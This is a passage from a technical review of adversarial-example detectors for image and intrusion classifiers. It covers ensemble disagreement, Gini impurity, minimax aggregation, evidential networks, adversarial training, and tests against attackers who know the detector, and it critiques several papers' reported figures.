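The rise in AUROC for SPSA from 0.758 with attack-specific detection to 0.943 with two-stage detection is just as puzzling. The average weights for gradient attacks are 0.294, 0.452 and 0.253, which differ from the SPSA weights by at most 0.006. Such a small change can't plausibly have that effect. Switching between categories is also an unlikely cause, because the gradient attacks had low average distances (0.15 to 0.25) and so should mostly have kept the gradient weights. Olukola and Rahimi suggest that the category weights avoid overfitting to single attacks, but that doesn't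 explain why almost identical weights gave such different results.

The comparison between clean and attacked flows also seems unfair because, judging by the F1 scores, the clean test flows appear to be benign traffic only. The paper calculates F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for each class and then averages over classes. If every clean flow is benign, the ordinary ensemble's accuracy of 98.3% gives an F1 of 0.991 for the benign class and 0 for any class it predicts by mistake. Averaging over two classes gives 49.6%, exactly the published value. The same calculation with three classes reproduces the published values for AMDS (32.7%) and for an adversarially trained ensemble (33.2%).

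The F1 scores on attacked flows don't fit this pattern, so those flows probably include real intrusions. A detector could then get a high AUROC by separating intrusions from benign traffic, even without any adversarial changes. The $L_2$ version of PGD moves each feature by only about 0.002 standard deviations on average, and such small changes are unlikely to explain an AUROC of 0.885.

Most of the gradient attacks also failed. Olukola and Rahimi aimed for an attack success rate above 50%, but the ordinary ensemble still classified 95.9% of the FGSM flows correctly. The 50% figure may refer to a single model that the attacks targeted directly.

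At its actual threshold, which was tuned for 10% false alarms, the system flagged only 2.4% of FGSM flows, 1.8% of $L_\infty$ PGD flows and 14.0% of $L_2$ PGD flows. A detector that catches 2.4% of attacks at 10% false alarms can have an AUROC of at most $0.1 \times 0.024 + 0.9 = 0.902$, which is below the reported 0.943. The 2.4% detection rate and the 0.943 AUROC can both be right only if the real false alarm rate was under 6%.

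A screening step may be part of the reason. To save computation, the system accepts any flow if the ensemble's maximum probability is above 0.85 and the disagreement is below 0.15. But with six members and seven classes, the disagreement as defined can never reach 0.15, even if all six members are certain of different labels. Unless the system rescales it first, maximum probability alone decides which flows skip the detector, and an attack that the ensemble classifies with a probability above 0.85 is accepted however far it is from normal traffic. Screening accepted 76.5% of flows, and the full system flagged only 9.0%. If these percentages come from the main test of 2,000 clean and 3,500 attacked flows, the system caught at most about 14% of the attacks.

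### What AMDS gains and costs

AMDS also tries to correct the labels of flagged flows. It weights the six classifiers by the cube of their accuracy on the suspected category of attack, so a classifier with 90% accuracy counts about 3.4 times as much as one with 60%. This raised accuracy from 54.5% to 83.8% on injection and from 49.1% to 55.2% on morphing, but lowered it from 92.5% to 91.0% on the gradient attacks.

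The ablation removes one component at a time. "Attacked flows" is the average over the seven attacks, which the paper calls overall accuracy.

| Configuration | Accuracy, attacked flows | F1, attacked flows | Accuracy, clean flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 84.9% | 73.0% | 96.3% |
| Generic detection weights only | 81.4% | 63.2% | 98.1% |
| Equal votes for the six classifiers | 81.1% | 61.0% | 99.5% |
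| No attack-specific weights | 81.2% | 62.1% | 98.1% |

The ordinary ensemble got 80.9% on attacked flows, so removing any one component loses most of the gain. The components seem to help only when used together, and the 3.5 to 3.8 points credited to each can't be added up.

AMDS classifies 96.3% of clean flows correctly, compared with 98.3% for the ordinary ensemble, so it makes more than twice as many errors on them. With the attack mix used in the test, AMDS gains 3.9 points of accuracy on attacked flows and loses 2.0 on clean ones, so it improves accuracy over all traffic only if more than about a third of the flows are attacks. A network where a missed attack does far more harm than a false alarm could still benefit at a lower share.

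On a second data set, with 190 features, AMDS didn't improve accuracy on attacked flows, which was 52.9% without it and 52.7% with it. Olukola and Rahimi argue that the same budget per feature makes an attack stronger when there are more features, here by a factor of $\sqrt{190/77} \approx 1.57$. If so, halving the budget should have made the attack about 20% weaker than on the first data set. But at half the budget the ordinary ensemble's accuracy stayed at 51.5%, and AMDS added only 0.5 points. The number of features therefore doesn't explain the failure.

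The adaptive test is weak as well. One attack started from benign flows and tried random directions, and the other started from FGSM examples and followed approximate gradients. Both tried to lower the suspicion score while keeping the label wrong, and neither lowered it at all. Olukola and Rahimi suggest that the three signals may place conflicting demands on the attacker, but it is at least as likely that the attacks searched poorly. Four of the six classifiers are built from decision trees, whose outputs don't respond to most small changes, so approximate gradients would often be zero. An attacker could reduce the distance term, which has a simple exact gradient, by moving the flow towards the average of normal traffic.

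The 4.2% success rate they report for the stronger adaptive attack is the ordinary ensemble's error rate on those flows. They contrast it with rates above 50% for standard attacks, but by the same measure, FGSM succeeded 4.9% of the time and $L_\infty$ PGD 4.5%. The adaptive attack result is therefore not evidence of whether the detector resists attack.

### Minimax aggregation

A defender may have several ready-made detectors but no data for choosing weights. Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection*, derived a merging rule for this case. Detector $k$ gives a probability $q_k$ that the input is adversarial, and the rule looks for one merged probability $q$ that is never too far from any of them:

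$$\min_q \max_k D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_k \,\|\, q)$$

The divergence here compares distributions over two outcomes, adversarial and clean. The solution is a weighted average of the detectors' probabilities, with the weights computed separately for each input. The best weights maximise the mutual information between the choice of detector and the outcome, a quantity that also measures disagreement in an ensemble.

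With only two outcomes, the rule has a simple consequence. The divergence from $q$ grows as a detector's probability moves away from $q$ in either direction, so only the highest probability, $a$, and the lowest, $b$, affect the answer. Setting their divergences equal gives

$$\log \frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{H(b) - H(a)}{a - b}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a two-outcome distribution in nats. If four detectors return 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the merged probability is 0.5, while a plain average would be 0.3. It is also 0.5 if they return 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The number of detectors that agree makes no difference, so a confident minority can't be outvoted, but one bad detector can do a lot of damage.

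The rule also never uses ground-truth labels for whether inputs are adversarial. It minimises the largest distance from the detectors' verdicts rather than the error rate. It works well only if at least one detector recognises each attack and the others raise few false alarms.

Granese and colleagues merged four small neural networks that read only the classifier's logits. Each had learned from PGD examples made with one of the four objectives in MEAD: cross-entropy, Kullback-Leibler, Fisher-Rao or Gini. The "Gini detector" is therefore a network trained on attacks that raise impurity, not a threshold on impurity. They compared the merged detector with natural scene statistics, under MEAD's rule that a detector must catch every successful attack on an image. The results on CIFAR-10 include:

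| Attacks run on each image | AUROC, scene statistics | AUROC, merged | False alarms at 95% detection, scene statistics | False alarms at 95% detection, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $L_2$ budget 0.25, four objectives | 0.532 | 0.571 | 91.2% | 90.5% |
| PGD, $L_2$ budget 2, four objectives | 0.826 | 0.919 | 62.3% | 24.1% |
| DeepFool | 0.570 | 0.819 | 91.7% | 54.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner, $L_2$ | 0.564 | 0.534 | 90.8% | 92.2% |
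| Twelve attacks, $L_\infty$ budget 0.0625 | 0.960 | 0.920 | 17.2% | 29.6% |
| Thirteen attacks, $L_\infty$ budget 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.889 | 99.9% | 40.8% |

The large gain in the last row is misleading because it comes from the Square Attack, on which scene statistics alone had an AUROC of 0.094. The merged detector did well against PGD with large budgets but poorly against PGD with small ones, and its performance against Carlini-Wagner was close to chance.

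The budget of the training attacks strongly affected the results. When the four networks were trained on PGD with a budget of 0.03125, the merged AUROC was 0.911 on DeepFool and 0.583 on the group of attacks with a budget of 0.5. Training with a budget of 0.5 gave 0.563 on DeepFool and 0.913 on the large-budget group. The networks seem to have learned the logits typical of one distance past the decision boundary. All four were trained at the same budget, so they shared this weakness and merging couldn't remove it. Merging networks trained at different budgets, or adding a plain impurity score to detect attacks near the boundary, might have worked better, but Granese and colleagues tested neither.

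### The 2024 version

Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida (2024), in *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks*, kept the same objective but changed how they compute the weights. The 2023 version used a general-purpose optimiser. The new one uses the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which information theorists developed to find the capacity of a communication channel. It starts with equal weights, and at each step computes the merged probability $q$ and updates

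$$w_k \leftarrow \frac{w_k \, e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_k \| q)}}{\sum_j w_j \, e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_j \| q)}}$$

so detectors far from the current compromise gain weight. This cut the time for one set of attacks from 95 seconds to 5 and left the results almost unchanged, as it should, since both methods solve the same problem.

"Zero-shot" means the merging step needs no training data. The four networks were still trained on attacks, and a defender needs clean data to set the threshold for a particular false alarm rate.

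The 2024 paper also bounds the error on attacks that are new to every member. The error on a new attack is at most the error on the known attacks, plus a distance between the new and old adversarial examples, plus a term for any change in how inputs should be labelled. The distance ranges from 0 to 2. If some test flags new and old examples at rates that differ by at least 50 percentage points, the distance is at least 1 and the bound is uninformative, because an error rate can't exceed 1. A defender also can't compute the distance without examples of the new attack.

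Adding a fifth detector sometimes helped a lot. In the 2023 experiments, feature squeezing raised the AUROC on Carlini-Wagner from 0.534 to 0.864, and scene statistics raised it from 0.823 to 0.899 on the twelve attacks with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.03125. Both added detectors use the image or simplified copies of it, which the four logit networks do not receive as input. These are favourable cases, because Granese and colleagues tried each added detector only where it had beaten the original four.

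Some of the 2024 results are less favourable, such as those in the table for PGD with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.0625 on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. Each row includes only the attack objectives that its networks were trained on. Scene statistics alone had an AUROC of 0.912 in every row.

| Networks merged | AUROC without scene statistics | AUROC with scene statistics |
|---|---|---|
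| Kullback-Leibler and Gini | 0.944 | 0.996 |
| Fisher-Rao and Gini | 0.936 | 0.945 |
| Cross-entropy and Gini | 0.947 | 0.895 |
| All four | 0.946 | 0.874 |

The same detector improved results in one pairing and worsened them in another, and the full set performed worse than scene statistics alone. The merged probability depends only on the highest and lowest probabilities, so a new detector affects it only on inputs where its own probability is one of those two. If that probability is extreme and wrong, it pulls the merged probability the wrong way, regardless of how many other detectors give a different result. This is a reason to test every new detector in the combination at a fixed false alarm rate, even if it performs well alone.

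The Gini network was weak alone and caught none of the Fisher-Rao PGD attacks in one test. But when Granese and colleagues tried every combination of the five detectors, the best combinations included it because it caught attacks that the other networks missed.

Merging the four networks gave little protection against attacks that targeted them. When the attacks targeted the classifier and all four networks together, the AUROC on one group fell from 0.959 to 0.365. After the networks had trained on such attacks, the merged detector reached 0.546, compared with 0.362 for the best single network, but this was still close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

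### Many detectors on the same logits

*HOLMES* (Wen, 2024) describes a system of many small detectors that use only logits. Wen finished the work in 2020, before the minimax rule. Wen compared 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images per attack, on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and found that the attacked images had a lower largest logit and less variance among their logits. The system is based on this difference. The largest logit was below 10 for most attacked images and between 10 and 70 for clean ones. In one example, a clean 3 had a logit of 53.3 for "3" and 15.4 for "9", and the attack lowered the first and raised the second until the logit for "9" was larger.

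Wen varies the detectors by specialising some in one predicted label and giving others only the top few logits. After training on two attacks, the system reportedly detected over 99% of adversarial examples, with an AUROC above 0.97 even on attacks not used in training.

The observation about logits came from FGSM and from the Carlini-Wagner attack at its default settings, which stops at the boundary. Ozbulak and colleagues observed the opposite for attacks that continue past it. Wen found that raising the attack's confidence reduced accuracy slightly and a further countermeasure restored it to 99%. An attacker who targeted one detector needed ten times as much noise, and other detectors still caught the result. An attack on half of the detectors failed to converge.

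These detectors all rely on the classifier's logits. If an attack gives an image the same logits as a typical clean image of the wrong class, no combination of detectors that read only logits can tell the two images apart.

ENAD (2021) uses logistic regression to combine three scores computed at several of the classifier's hidden layers: local intrinsic dimensionality, the Mahalanobis distance and the score of a one-class support vector machine, which measures whether an input falls inside the region occupied by clean data. These scores can reveal unusual activations even when the classifier's output looks ordinary, so ENAD is a more promising complement to Gini impurity than another output score. It needs access to the classifier's internals, and fitting the regression requires examples of attacks.

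### A partner outside the classifier

Hidden layers and outputs both come from the network under attack, so a signal from outside that network could have more independent errors. Scene statistics are one such signal, since they depend only on pixels. Another is CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, which can label an image by selecting the best-fitting description. If the classifier assigns 99% probability to a photograph showing a speed limit sign but CLIP scores "a stop sign" as a much better match, the mismatch is suspicious even though the impurity is close to zero.

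Flagging every mismatch would cause too many false alarms. If the classifier is right on 95% of clean images and CLIP on 90%, their labels differ on at least 5% of clean images and possibly as many as 15%. A better score is the probability CLIP gives to the classifier's label, with a threshold set on clean data. That score can be combined with impurity under the "any" rule, with each detector allowed about 2.5% false alarms.

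CLIP's errors are not fully independent either. Both models may perform poorly on the same blurred photographs, which raises false alarms on hard images, and an attack on the classifier may transfer to CLIP. CLIP's weights are public, so an attacker who knows about it can target both models together. The builder therefore needs to measure how many of the attacks that impurity misses also fool CLIP, first with attacks on the classifier alone and then with attacks on both.

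## Adding the score to a hardened or retrained classifier

An output score depends on the classifier's confidence, which training determines. A defender who hardens or retrains the classifier, or cleans its inputs, therefore also changes the detector and has to calibrate and test it again.

### Adversarial training lowers confidence

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained image classifiers with normally trained networks of the same architectures. The adversarially trained networks were generally less confident in both right and wrong answers, even on clean images.

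A threshold set for the original network is useless if hardening makes the network less confident on clean images. If the detector flags any impurity above 0.2 and the hardened network gives clean images a maximum probability of 70%, their impurity is at least 0.42 and the detector flags them all. Recalibrating restores the intended false alarm rate, but the new threshold may be above 0.5, and the detector then misses attacks that split the probability evenly between two classes. Hardened networks also misclassify more clean images, often around 15% on CIFAR-10. These tend to be the images the network is least certain about, and they alone can account for all the false alarms that a 5% limit allows.

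Hardening a classifier makes its confidence useful for detecting PGD attacks. Grabinski and colleagues used maximum probability to separate attacked images that fooled the classifier from clean images that it got right. Against PGD, this failed completely on the ordinary networks but worked on the hardened ones. Against the Square Attack, it worked almost as well on the ordinary networks as on the hardened ones. They suspect that hardened networks overfit to the gradient attacks used in training. But their version of the Square Attack stopped when the label changed, which would leave an ordinary network uncertain too. They also left out clean images that the classifier got wrong, so a real detector would have more false alarms than their curves suggest.

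Hardening a classifier against the usual attacks may not protect it from attacks with other goals. In one set of experiments in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), attacks that targeted entropy left an adversarially trained model less accurate than an undefended one at every attack strength tested. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) argues that adversarial training corrects confident mistakes but neglects correct answers given with too little confidence. The paper shows an altered image that a network labelled correctly with only 2.3% probability. The Gini impurity of that output must be at least 0.977, so an attacker could use such images to cause false alarms.

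Another option is to leave the classifier as it is. *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* (2025) found that adversarial training mixes the internal features of clean and attacked images, while ordinary training keeps them separate. It therefore uses an ordinary network and flags images whose entropy is too low or too high. Successful white-box attacks tended to give low entropy, and black-box attacks such as the Square Attack often gave high entropy.

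### Higher robust accuracy, worse ranking

Adversarial training methods also differ in how well the trained network's uncertainty separates wrong predictions from right ones. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, measured this separation for the same networks trained with several methods. They attacked the networks with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

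Their main measure, AUGRC, is the chance that a prediction is both accepted and wrong, averaged over all possible acceptance rates. It combines accuracy with ranking. If $e$ is the error rate and $A$ the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from right ones, then

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = \frac{e^2}{2} + e(1-e)(1-A)$$

The formula follows from comparing two random predictions. AUGRC is the chance that the first is wrong and the classifier is more confident in it than in the second. If both are wrong, this happens half the time, and if only the first is wrong, it happens with probability $1 - A$.

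Solving for $A$ separates the ranking from the accuracy. The last two columns below come from applying this calculation to the published averages for CIFAR-10 with basic data augmentation. TRADES also penalises differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images, and IKL-AT is a later method of the same kind. EV-AT is the evidential method that Sournac and colleagues propose.

| Training method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | AUGRC, clean | AUGRC, attacked | AUROC, clean | AUROC, attacked |
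|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.1% | 51.6% | 2.79% | 12.32% | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 52.9% | 3.83% | 12.82% | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 3.48% | 11.27% | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| EV-AT | 88.2% | 55.4% | 2.20% | 10.70% | 0.86 | 0.97 |

IKL-AT classifies attacked images more accurately than standard adversarial training, but it ranks its mistakes less well on both clean and attacked images. Its AUGRC on attacked images is still better (lower) because it makes fewer mistakes. EV-AT improves accuracy, but here it ranks mistakes about as well as standard adversarial training.

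The AUROCs for attacked images look surprisingly high. AutoAttack's usual implementation returns the original image if every attack on it fails. If Sournac and colleagues used it that way, the correct answers in this test are on unaltered images that were hard to attack, and the network was probably confident on those images.

Even so, many confident mistakes remain. With a different augmentation, three of the methods could accept only 18% to 26% of the attacked images while keeping wrong labels to at most 5% of those accepted. They classified 50% to 55% of these images correctly, so with a perfect ranking they could have accepted more than half. Sournac and colleagues did not include an ordinarily trained network or set a threshold on clean images, so their results don't show how much hardening changes the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of, say, 5%.

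### Reverse cross-entropy

Some training methods try to make the output distribution itself more revealing. In *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Pang, Du and colleagues used the probabilities of the classes that the network did not predict. Their score, non-maximal entropy, leaves out the predicted class $\hat y$, rescales the other probabilities to sum to one, and takes their entropy:

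$$-\sum_{i \neq \hat y} q_i \log q_i, \qquad q_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \neq \hat y} p_j}$$

A low value is suspicious. In the road-sign example, the clean stop sign scores 0.58, close to the maximum of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The small shift and the doubled shift both score 0.09, because "stop" gets nearly all the probability not assigned to "speed limit". The score doesn't depend on how confident the network is in its top class, so it can catch the confident attack that impurity ranks as safer than the clean sign. It needs at least three classes, because with two, only one remains after the top class is removed.

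An ordinary network doesn't spread the leftover probability evenly on clean images. A photograph of a cat will usually give more of it to "dog" than to "truck". Reverse cross-entropy trains the network to spread it evenly. With $k$ classes and true class $y$, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i \neq y} \log p_i$$

This loss is lowest when the true class has zero probability and the other classes have equal probabilities, so the network learns to rank the true class last. After training, the system reverses the sign of every logit. For example, logits of −6, 0 and 0 give probabilities of 0.1%, 49.9% and 49.9%, and reversing them gives 99.5%, 0.25% and 0.25%. The new loss barely affected accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a 32-layer network had an error rate of 7.0% with it and 7.1% with ordinary cross-entropy.

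The AUROCs below are for attacks on that network that did not account for the detector. Each cell lists the AUROC for ordinary training, then for reverse cross-entropy.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Maximum probability | Non-maximal entropy | Kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.715 → 0.926 | 0.669 → 0.914 | 0.997 → 0.980 |
| BIM | 0.000 → 0.007 | 0.646 → 0.702 | 1.000 → 1.000 |
| JSMA | 0.992 → 0.995 | 0.273 → 0.919 | 0.858 → 0.954 |
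| Carlini-Wagner | 0.995 → 0.996 | 0.502 → 0.947 | 0.953 → 0.982 |
| Carlini-Wagner, $\kappa = 10$ | 0.000 → 0.002 | 0.288 → 0.536 | 0.754 → 0.918 |

The new training made non-maximal entropy a much better detector, but not against BIM and the high-confidence Carlini-Wagner attack, where a defender most needs it. Non-maximal entropy reached only 0.702 on BIM and 0.536 on the Carlini-Wagner attack, and maximum probability remained useless on both. Pang and colleagues instead recommend kernel density, which measures how close an input's hidden-layer activations are to those of training images with the same label.

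Pang and colleagues also attacked the kernel density detector directly. On CIFAR-10, the detector scored 88% of the resulting examples as at least as typical as the median training image. The attack had to change images about three times as much as on the ordinary network, and they describe the noise as visible. But the root-mean-square change was 3.9 colour levels out of 255, small compared with the 8 levels per value that later experimenters often allow.

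Stutz and colleagues proposed confidence-calibrated adversarial training in 2020. As Grabinski and colleagues describe it, this method trains the network to give a uniform output on attacked images, instead of the right label, and a fully confident output on clean images. It also aims to keep confidence low on changes larger than those used in training. With ten classes, a uniform output has an impurity of 0.9, so the method suits a detector that uses impurity. It protects the system only if the system rejects uncertain inputs, because the network is no longer trained to label strongly attacked images correctly.

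### Evidential classifiers

An evidential classifier returns a distribution over possible output distributions. For each class $i$ it computes a non-negative amount of evidence $e_i$ and sets $\alpha_i = e_i + 1$. The $\alpha_i$ are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. Its mean gives class $i$ the probability $\alpha_i / S$, where $S$ is the sum of all the $\alpha_i$. A common measure of uncertainty is $k/S$, where $k$ is the number of classes.

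Suppose a classifier of three road signs assigns evidence of 1 to every class. The average output is one third for each class, and the uncertainty is 3/6, or 0.5. With evidence of 19 for every class, the average output is the same but the uncertainty is 3/60, or 0.05. The first input is unfamiliar, while the second has strong evidence for three conflicting labels.

This separates the same two parts as the impurity split for an ensemble. If the average output has impurity $G$, the summed variance of the class probabilities is $G/(S+1)$, which is 0.095 for the first input and 0.011 for the second. A single forward pass therefore estimates disagreement, with no need to train several networks.

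Attacks that produce confident predictions can still escape detection, as they can with an ensemble. Every $\alpha_i$ is at least 1, so a maximum probability of $m$ requires $S$ to be at least $(k-1)/(1-m)$. With ten classes and $m = 0.99$, $S$ is at least 900 and the uncertainty is at most 0.011, whether or not the predicted label is right.

EV-AT addresses this by training the network to keep the logarithms of the $\alpha_i$ similar on clean and attacked versions of an image. Removing that part of the training lowered accuracy, averaged over clean and attacked images, from 71.5% to 20.1%. Accuracy on clean images must then have been at most about 40%, so the training had failed even without an attack. The result is therefore weak evidence of how an ordinary evidential classifier would behave under attack.

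### AEGIS

Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026), in *AEGIS*, used an evidential network as part of a separate detector. They tested it on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The detector has three stages:

1. A network sorts the image into one of six categories: clean or one of five kinds of attack.
2. An image classifier labels ten altered copies of the image. The detector computes how often the label changes, how much the labels vary, how similar the copies look to an early and a middle layer of the network, and their average entropy.
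3. An evidential network uses these five measures to choose one of the six categories and give an uncertainty.

| Input | Average entropy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.23 | – |
| FGSM | 1.12 | 0.961 |
| PGD | 1.45 | 0.942 |
| Patch (a conspicuous altered area) | 1.33 | 0.910 |
| Geometric (such as rotation or warping) | 1.38 | 0.883 |
| Functional (such as altered texture) | 1.41 | 0.894 |

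The gap between clean and attacked inputs looks large, but Boughdiri and colleagues report only averages. Without the spread, readers can't calculate how many attacks an entropy threshold would catch or how many clean images it would flag. Entropy alone also doesn't explain the detector's results, because FGSM had the lowest entropy of the attacks but the highest AUROC.

It is also unclear which output the entropy describes. The table's title attributes it to the evidential network, which chooses among six categories. An entropy of 1.45 nats would then limit the top category's probability to about 53%. Average confidence that low doesn't fit the reported accuracy of 93% and calibration error of 6.1% on PGD. If the entropy comes from the image classifier instead, PGD made that classifier uncertain, unlike in Kalita and Singh's experiments. The altered copies could explain the difference, since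 they can disturb a confident wrong label.

Boughdiri and colleagues write that they trained the evidential network only on clean images, but a network can't learn to tell five kinds of attack apart without examples of them.

They found that replacing the evidential stage with an ordinary softmax network lowered the overall AUROC from 0.921 to 0.858. On an unseen combination of PGD and geometric changes, the full detector scored 0.865. They did not test an attacker who knew about the detector or report the attack budgets. They compared it with other detectors only through a checklist of features. They describe the system as suitable for real-time use but did not measure its speed.

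### Scoring before and after cleaning

Some systems clean an input before classifying it, for example by smoothing or compressing an image. Cleaning may remove the attack, or it may remove only the uncertainty that would have revealed it. Suppose cleaning removes half of the shift in the road-sign example:

| Attack | Label before | Impurity before | Label after | Impurity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
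| Shift of 0.01 | Speed limit | 0.508 | Stop | 0.325 |
| Shift of 0.02 | Speed limit | 0.081 | Speed limit | 0.508 |

With a threshold of 0.2, a score computed before cleaning misses the larger attack. Cleaning moves the attacked image back to the decision boundary, where a second score detects the attack. But a cleaning method that replaces an image with a more typical one may make the classifier more confident in a wrong label, such as "speed limit sign". The score after cleaning is then low, and only the score before cleaning can detect the attack.

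The safest approach is to score the input both before and after cleaning and to check whether the output has changed. Feature squeezing makes this check, as did Pizarro and colleagues, who compared transcripts of speech before and after filtering. This approach takes two forward passes instead of one. If the system can run only one, scoring after cleaning makes more sense, because that score describes the label the system will use. There seems to be no published comparison of scoring before cleaning, after cleaning and both, so this advice is based on how the scores work.

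Each score needs its own threshold, calibrated on clean inputs that have gone through the same steps, and the total false alarm rate must stay within the limit. Cleaning an input can distort the model's uncertainty. In regression experiments in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, one cleaning method kept prediction errors stable but left uncertainty poorly calibrated. A test of the whole system must also attack the cleaning step, using an approximate gradient where necessary, as Kalita and Singh did for JPEG compression.

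### Choosing inputs for retraining

Developers can also use Gini impurity before deployment to choose inputs for retraining, as Feng and colleagues did with DeepGini. The reasoning is that a network improves most when retrained on the inputs it classifies with the least certainty.

Durán, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding the retraining of convolutional neural networks against adversarial inputs*, compared ways of choosing retraining inputs on five image data sets. They ranked the training inputs by Gini impurity, entropy, neuron coverage or one of two measures of how unusual an input is, or put them in random order, and then retrained on growing shares of each list. They either retrained from scratch on original and adversarial images, or started from the existing weights and used both kinds of image or only the adversarial ones. Half of the test set was original images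 and half was adversarial examples made with FGSM, BIM and Carlini-Wagner, the same attacks used in retraining.

Impurity or entropy gave the best accuracy, or came within 0.1 percentage points of it, in 11 of the 15 combinations of data set and method. But averaged over the published results, the gain over random choice was only about 0.35 percentage points for impurity and 0.34 for entropy. The largest gain was 2.1 points, for entropy on traffic signs. Random choice did better than impurity on CIFAR-10 when the network was retrained on adversarial images alone, with 65.3% accuracy against 64.0%.

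The stronger argument for impurity is that it saves work. On handwritten digits, retraining from the existing weights reached its best accuracy, 99.2%, with the quarter of the data that had the highest impurity. With random selection, retraining needed all the data to reach 98.7%. Computing impurity took less than a minute on each data set, while computing neuron coverage took one to seven hours. Durán and colleagues used the test set to choose the best share of each list, so the accuracies and savings may be slightly overstated.

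A later comparison was less favourable to impurity. In *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, Rahman and Eisty (2025) proposed a ranking that needs only the labels a network returns. They train a small substitute to imitate the network, make many slightly altered copies of it, and give priority to inputs whose predicted label changes in many of the copies. They compared this with other rankings in 24 set-ups, which combined two data sets, two networks, two attacks and three ways of altering the substitute.

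The new ranking found misclassified inputs better than impurity did in 10 of 12 set-ups for FGSM but only 4 of 12 for JSMA. But the published detection figures are hard to trust. On FGSM digits, one network got about 42% of the inputs wrong, and random choice had a fault detection rate of 0.87. Random choice would need to select about 87% of all the inputs to reach that rate. No method selecting that many could score below 0.69, but one scored 0.18. In another set-up, random choice scored 1.06, although the maximum is 1. The order within the selected inputs made no difference, since the rescaled APFD was close to 0.5 for both impurity and the new ranking.

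Rahman and Eisty then retrained the networks on the selected inputs and measured accuracy on adversarial images they had held back. Averaged over the 24 set-ups, the changes were:

| How the inputs were chosen | Average change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| At random | +11.7 |
| Substitute network | +8.8 |
| Maximum probability | +5.6 |
| Impurity | +3.7 |
| Entropy | +1.6 |

The new ranking beat impurity in 18 of the 24 set-ups, but random choice beat impurity in 16 and had the highest average of the five methods. Impurity did worst with one of the two networks on FGSM images, where retraining lowered accuracy in five of six set-ups, once by 31.8 points.

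One possible reason is that sorting inputs by impurity puts confident mistakes last. The network is then retrained mostly on attacks that stop near a decision boundary, and on few of the confident ones that the impurity detector also misses. Durán and colleagues usually mixed in original training images, which may have prevented such large losses. A developer should therefore include some randomly chosen inputs and some confident attacks, and check that retraining on this selection works better than retraining on a random one of the same size.

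## Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

An attacker who knows that a system rejects inputs with high impurity must cause a wrong label while keeping impurity low enough to be accepted. These goals barely conflict, because raising the wrong class's probability far enough achieves both. The doubled shift in the road-sign example gets past a threshold of 0.2 even though it was not designed to evade the detector, so keeping the score secret gives little protection.

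Adding a lower threshold narrows the range of scores the detector accepts, but it still has to accept clean inputs. Suppose the detector flags any impurity below 0.01 or above 0.2, and two classes hold nearly all the probability. An attack then passes if the wrong class's logit exceeds the other class's by between about 2.1 and 5.3.

The detector can still force an attacker to make a larger change to the input. In the road-sign example, a shift of just under 0.01 is enough to change the label, but the attack needs a shift of about 0.0166 to also get the output's impurity below 0.2. The detector therefore stops an attacker who is limited to a shift of 0.015, but not one who can use a shift of 0.02. Its value against an informed attacker depends on how much it increases the smallest successful change, and on whether a person or another part of the system would notice the increase.

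### Hendrycks and Gimpel's constrained test

Hendrycks and Gimpel measured this effect in one of the earliest tests of its kind. They took CIFAR-10 images that the classifier labelled correctly and computed the Kullback-Leibler divergence of each output from the uniform distribution, which ranks inputs in the reverse order of entropy. They then searched for adversarial examples whose divergence stayed close to the clean average. They allowed the search 1,000 steps and repeated it with three limits on the distance from that average, set as fractions of the standard deviation among clean images.

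| Allowed distance from the clean average | $L_2$ change | $L_\infty$ change | Searches that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.43 | 0.081 | 100% |
| One standard deviation | 1.38 | 0.103 | 83% |
| Half a standard deviation | 1.08 | 0.101 | 63% |
| A quarter of a standard deviation | 2.82 | 0.153 | 70% |

Requiring the adversarial image to produce a typical classifier output made the $L_2$ change 2.5 to 6.6 times as large, and some searches for such an image failed. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that an attacker can manipulate the score, but only by making a worse adversarial image.

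The figures depend on how good the search was. Any image within a quarter of a standard deviation is also within half of one, so loosening the limit can't make the task harder. Yet the search succeeded 63% of the time with the looser limit and 70% with the tighter one. If both tests used the same images, the search must have missed some adversarial examples. A better search might also have found smaller changes.

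It's also unclear whether people would notice the larger changes. An $L_2$ change of 1.08, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each colour value by about 5 on a scale of 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, call changes averaging 1.1 on the same data set imperceptible.

### What later evaluations changed

Carlini and Wagner re-examined ten published detectors and found that an attacker who knew about the detector could evade every one of them.

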